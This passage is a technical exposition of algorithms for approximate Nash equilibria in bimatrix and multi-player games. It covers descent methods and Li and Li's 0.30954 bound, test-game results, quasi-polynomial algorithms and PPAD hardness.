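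Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, lowered the guarantee to 1/3 + δ. If λ or μ is at most 1/2, or if both are at most 2/3, the bound λμ/(λ + μ) is already at most 1/3. If both are at least 2/3, the profile (w, z) has regrets of at most 1 − λ and 1 − μ, which are both at most 1/3. The difficult case, as in the example, is when one number lies between 1/2 and 2/3 and the other is above 2/3. If λ is the smaller number, the algorithm computes the row player's best response to an equal mixture of y and z. Depending on the payoffs, either the row player mixes this response with w, or the column player puts more weight on z. The construction is symmetric if μ is smaller. *On Tightness* shows that 1/3 is the best possible guarantee for this algorithm too.

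### Adding fix-one-side programs to the descent

Tsaknakis and Spirakis expected that getting below 1/3 would take a radically different method, perhaps a randomised one. The algorithm with which Li and Li reached 0.30954 + δ in October 2026 is deterministic and starts with the same descent:

1. Run the descent to get x, y, w and z.
2. Fix w and find the column strategy with the smallest larger regret, using the linear program above. Do the same for the row player with z fixed. The dual of each program gives a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed, which is a best response to the strategy that the program found.
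3. Fix each of these two new strategies in turn and solve the program again.
4. Find the best profile in which the row player mixes x with w and the column player mixes y with z.
5. Return the best of the five profiles from steps 2 to 4.

In the three-by-three game, w is row 3. The program in step 2 assigns probability 0.158 to column 1 and the rest to column 2, which lowers the larger regret to 0.158. The program's dual strategy is row 2. With row 2 fixed, the program in step 3 returns column 2, and the algorithm has found the exact equilibrium.

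The proof assumes that all five profiles have regret above some r. Each program then gives inequalities that hold against all strategies of one player, including those found by the other programs. Combining these inequalities eliminates the payoffs and leaves conditions on five weights: ρ and one from each of the four programs. No weights satisfy these conditions if r is above about 0.30954. Li and Li report that OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

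### Results on test games

Many games in GAMUT, the standard library of test games, have an equilibrium in pure strategies, which is easy to find by searching the cells. Fearnley and colleagues therefore added harder families of games to their tests of the older algorithms. One family is ranking games, in which each player chooses a costly level of effort and the higher score wins a prize. The table gives averages for ranking games with about 2,000 actions per player, on a desktop processor of the time.

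| Method | Average regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step algorithm | 0.32 | under 0.01 s |
| Best single cell | 0.18 | 149 s |
| Difference game, first algorithm | 0.15 | 6.8 s |
| Descent with δ = 0.2 | 0.06 | 46 s |
| Descent with δ = 0.001 | below 0.005 | 207 s |

The more accurate descent had the lowest regret in every family, but it exceeded the 15-minute time limit on 17% of the games. Its highest regret in these tests was 0.14, in a game where players distribute soldiers over several hills. Exact algorithms mostly failed to solve games with 1,000 actions within 15 minutes. However, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which moves from one candidate solution to the next until it reaches an equilibrium, solved ranking games quickly.

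To find worse cases, Fearnley and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters games and keeps those with the highest regret. It found a game with five actions per player in which the descent method had a regret of 0.3385, the worst case known until the method's guarantee was proved tight. The tuned difference-game algorithm had a regret of only 0.024 in the same game, although its guarantee is 0.364. In the worst game from a search against three methods at once, the regrets were 0.3189 for descent, 0.321 for the difference game and 0.324 for the best cell. Li and Li's algorithm must do better in that game, since its guarantee is lower than all three regrets.

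*On Tightness* describes a program that generates games in which descent can end at a regret of 0.3393. This rarely happens from a random start. Of about 19 million starting points in 49 such games, two led to a regret above 0.339 and the rest ended close to 0. In larger games, even a descent that starts next to the bad point usually escapes. Of 1,000 games with three actions per player, 752 had a bad point to which the descent kept returning after small changes, but none of the 280 games with ten or more actions did. If the descent ends badly, the paper recommends changing the strategies slightly and continuing, then restarting from a distant point if that fails.

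Restarting the threshold test does not help because it has no starting point to change. In 1,860 of the generated games, the profile it returned always had a regret of 0.3393. The values were below 0.382, so the test returned the low-value profile and never computed the other one. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's past actions, had a median regret of about 0.001, although its worst-case guarantee is only 1/2.

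These results favour using several methods in sequence. When both payoff matrices are available, one can start with the two separate zero-sum games and the difference game, check every resulting profile, and improve the best one with fix-one-side programs. This takes only a few linear programs and may already give a low enough regret for the application. If not, the next step is Li and Li's algorithm or, for a symmetric game, the repeated threshold tests, which have a limit of 0.2929. Keeping the best profile found at any stage preserves the last algorithm's guarantee.

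### Any constant error in quasi-polynomial time

An algorithm can reach any constant error ε if it is allowed more than polynomial time. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that short lists of actions, with on the order of log n/ε² entries, are enough for an ε-Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore try all pairs of such lists and run the four-step check on each. This takes time n^O(log n/ε²), which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only like log n. It is still impractical, because with 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, a list of ln n/ε² entries has length 691, and there are more than 10⁴⁹⁰ possible lists.

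Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some small constant ε, an essentially faster algorithm is impossible under an assumption about End-of-Line, a problem in PPAD. In this problem, two short circuits compute the next and the previous vertex on paths in a huge graph, and the task is to find another end of a path, given one end. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states the assumption that solving End-of-Line takes time exponential in the input length m, up to polylogarithmic losses in the exponent. Rubinstein's reduction turns an input of length m into a game with roughly n = 2^√m actions. Time 2^m is then about n^(log n), so a much faster algorithm for the game would contradict the assumption. Because ε is tiny and unspecified, the result does not conflict with polynomial-time algorithms for ε = 0.3095.

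The assumption resembles the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which is that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, claimed in preprints to have refuted that hypothesis with subexponential-time algorithms. Deng and colleagues, in their paper on hardness amplification, point out that this does not directly contradict the version for PPAD, because the reported algorithms save polylogarithmic factors in the exponent and the PPAD version already allows for savings of that size.

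### Three or more players

In a three-player game, the most that one player can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff the other two can hold that player to. Suppose a smuggler and two officers each choose one of two routes. The smuggler earns 0 if both officers choose the smuggler's route and 1 otherwise. By choosing each route with probability 1/2, the smuggler earns 1 with probability at least 1/2. No strategy guarantees more, because both officers could choose the route the smuggler is more likely to take.

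Suppose the officers choose their probabilities first, going to route 1 with probabilities p and q. They catch the smuggler there with probability pq, and on route 2 with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The smaller of these is at most 1/4, so the smuggler can always get through with probability at least 3/4. The officers could hold the smuggler to 1/2 by tossing a shared coin and going to the same route, but players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. The smuggler's floor is therefore 1/2 while the lowest cap is 3/4, so the game has no single value to compare with a threshold.

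With the older method of adding one player at a time, Li and Li's two-player bound of 0.30954 would give 1/(2 − 0.30954) ≈ 0.592 for three players. Dongchen Li, Hanyu Li and Xiaotie Deng reached 0.5 + δ, the best known guarantee, in 2026 by extending the descent method directly to three players. They found the algorithm with a reasoning language model and LegoNE, a program that computes the worst-case regret of a proposed combination of steps. Adding players one at a time to the three-player result gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five.

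Tang and colleagues prove that repeated extension can give a guarantee of at best 1 − 1/(N − c) for N players and some constant c, even when it starts from much better algorithms. Their own algorithm improves the guarantee for large N, but its guarantee also approaches 1 as N grows. Deng and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under the assumption about PPAD, because for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

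The proof converts a two-player game into a game with many more players, in which the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. An algorithm then tries to extract an approximate equilibrium of the original game from a profile of the large game. If it fails, every player in the large game has a deviation that earns close to 1, so the average regret is close to 1. Any profile with regret at most ε therefore yields an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game. The number of players in the large game depends on ε and the accuracy required in the original, but not on the number of actions.
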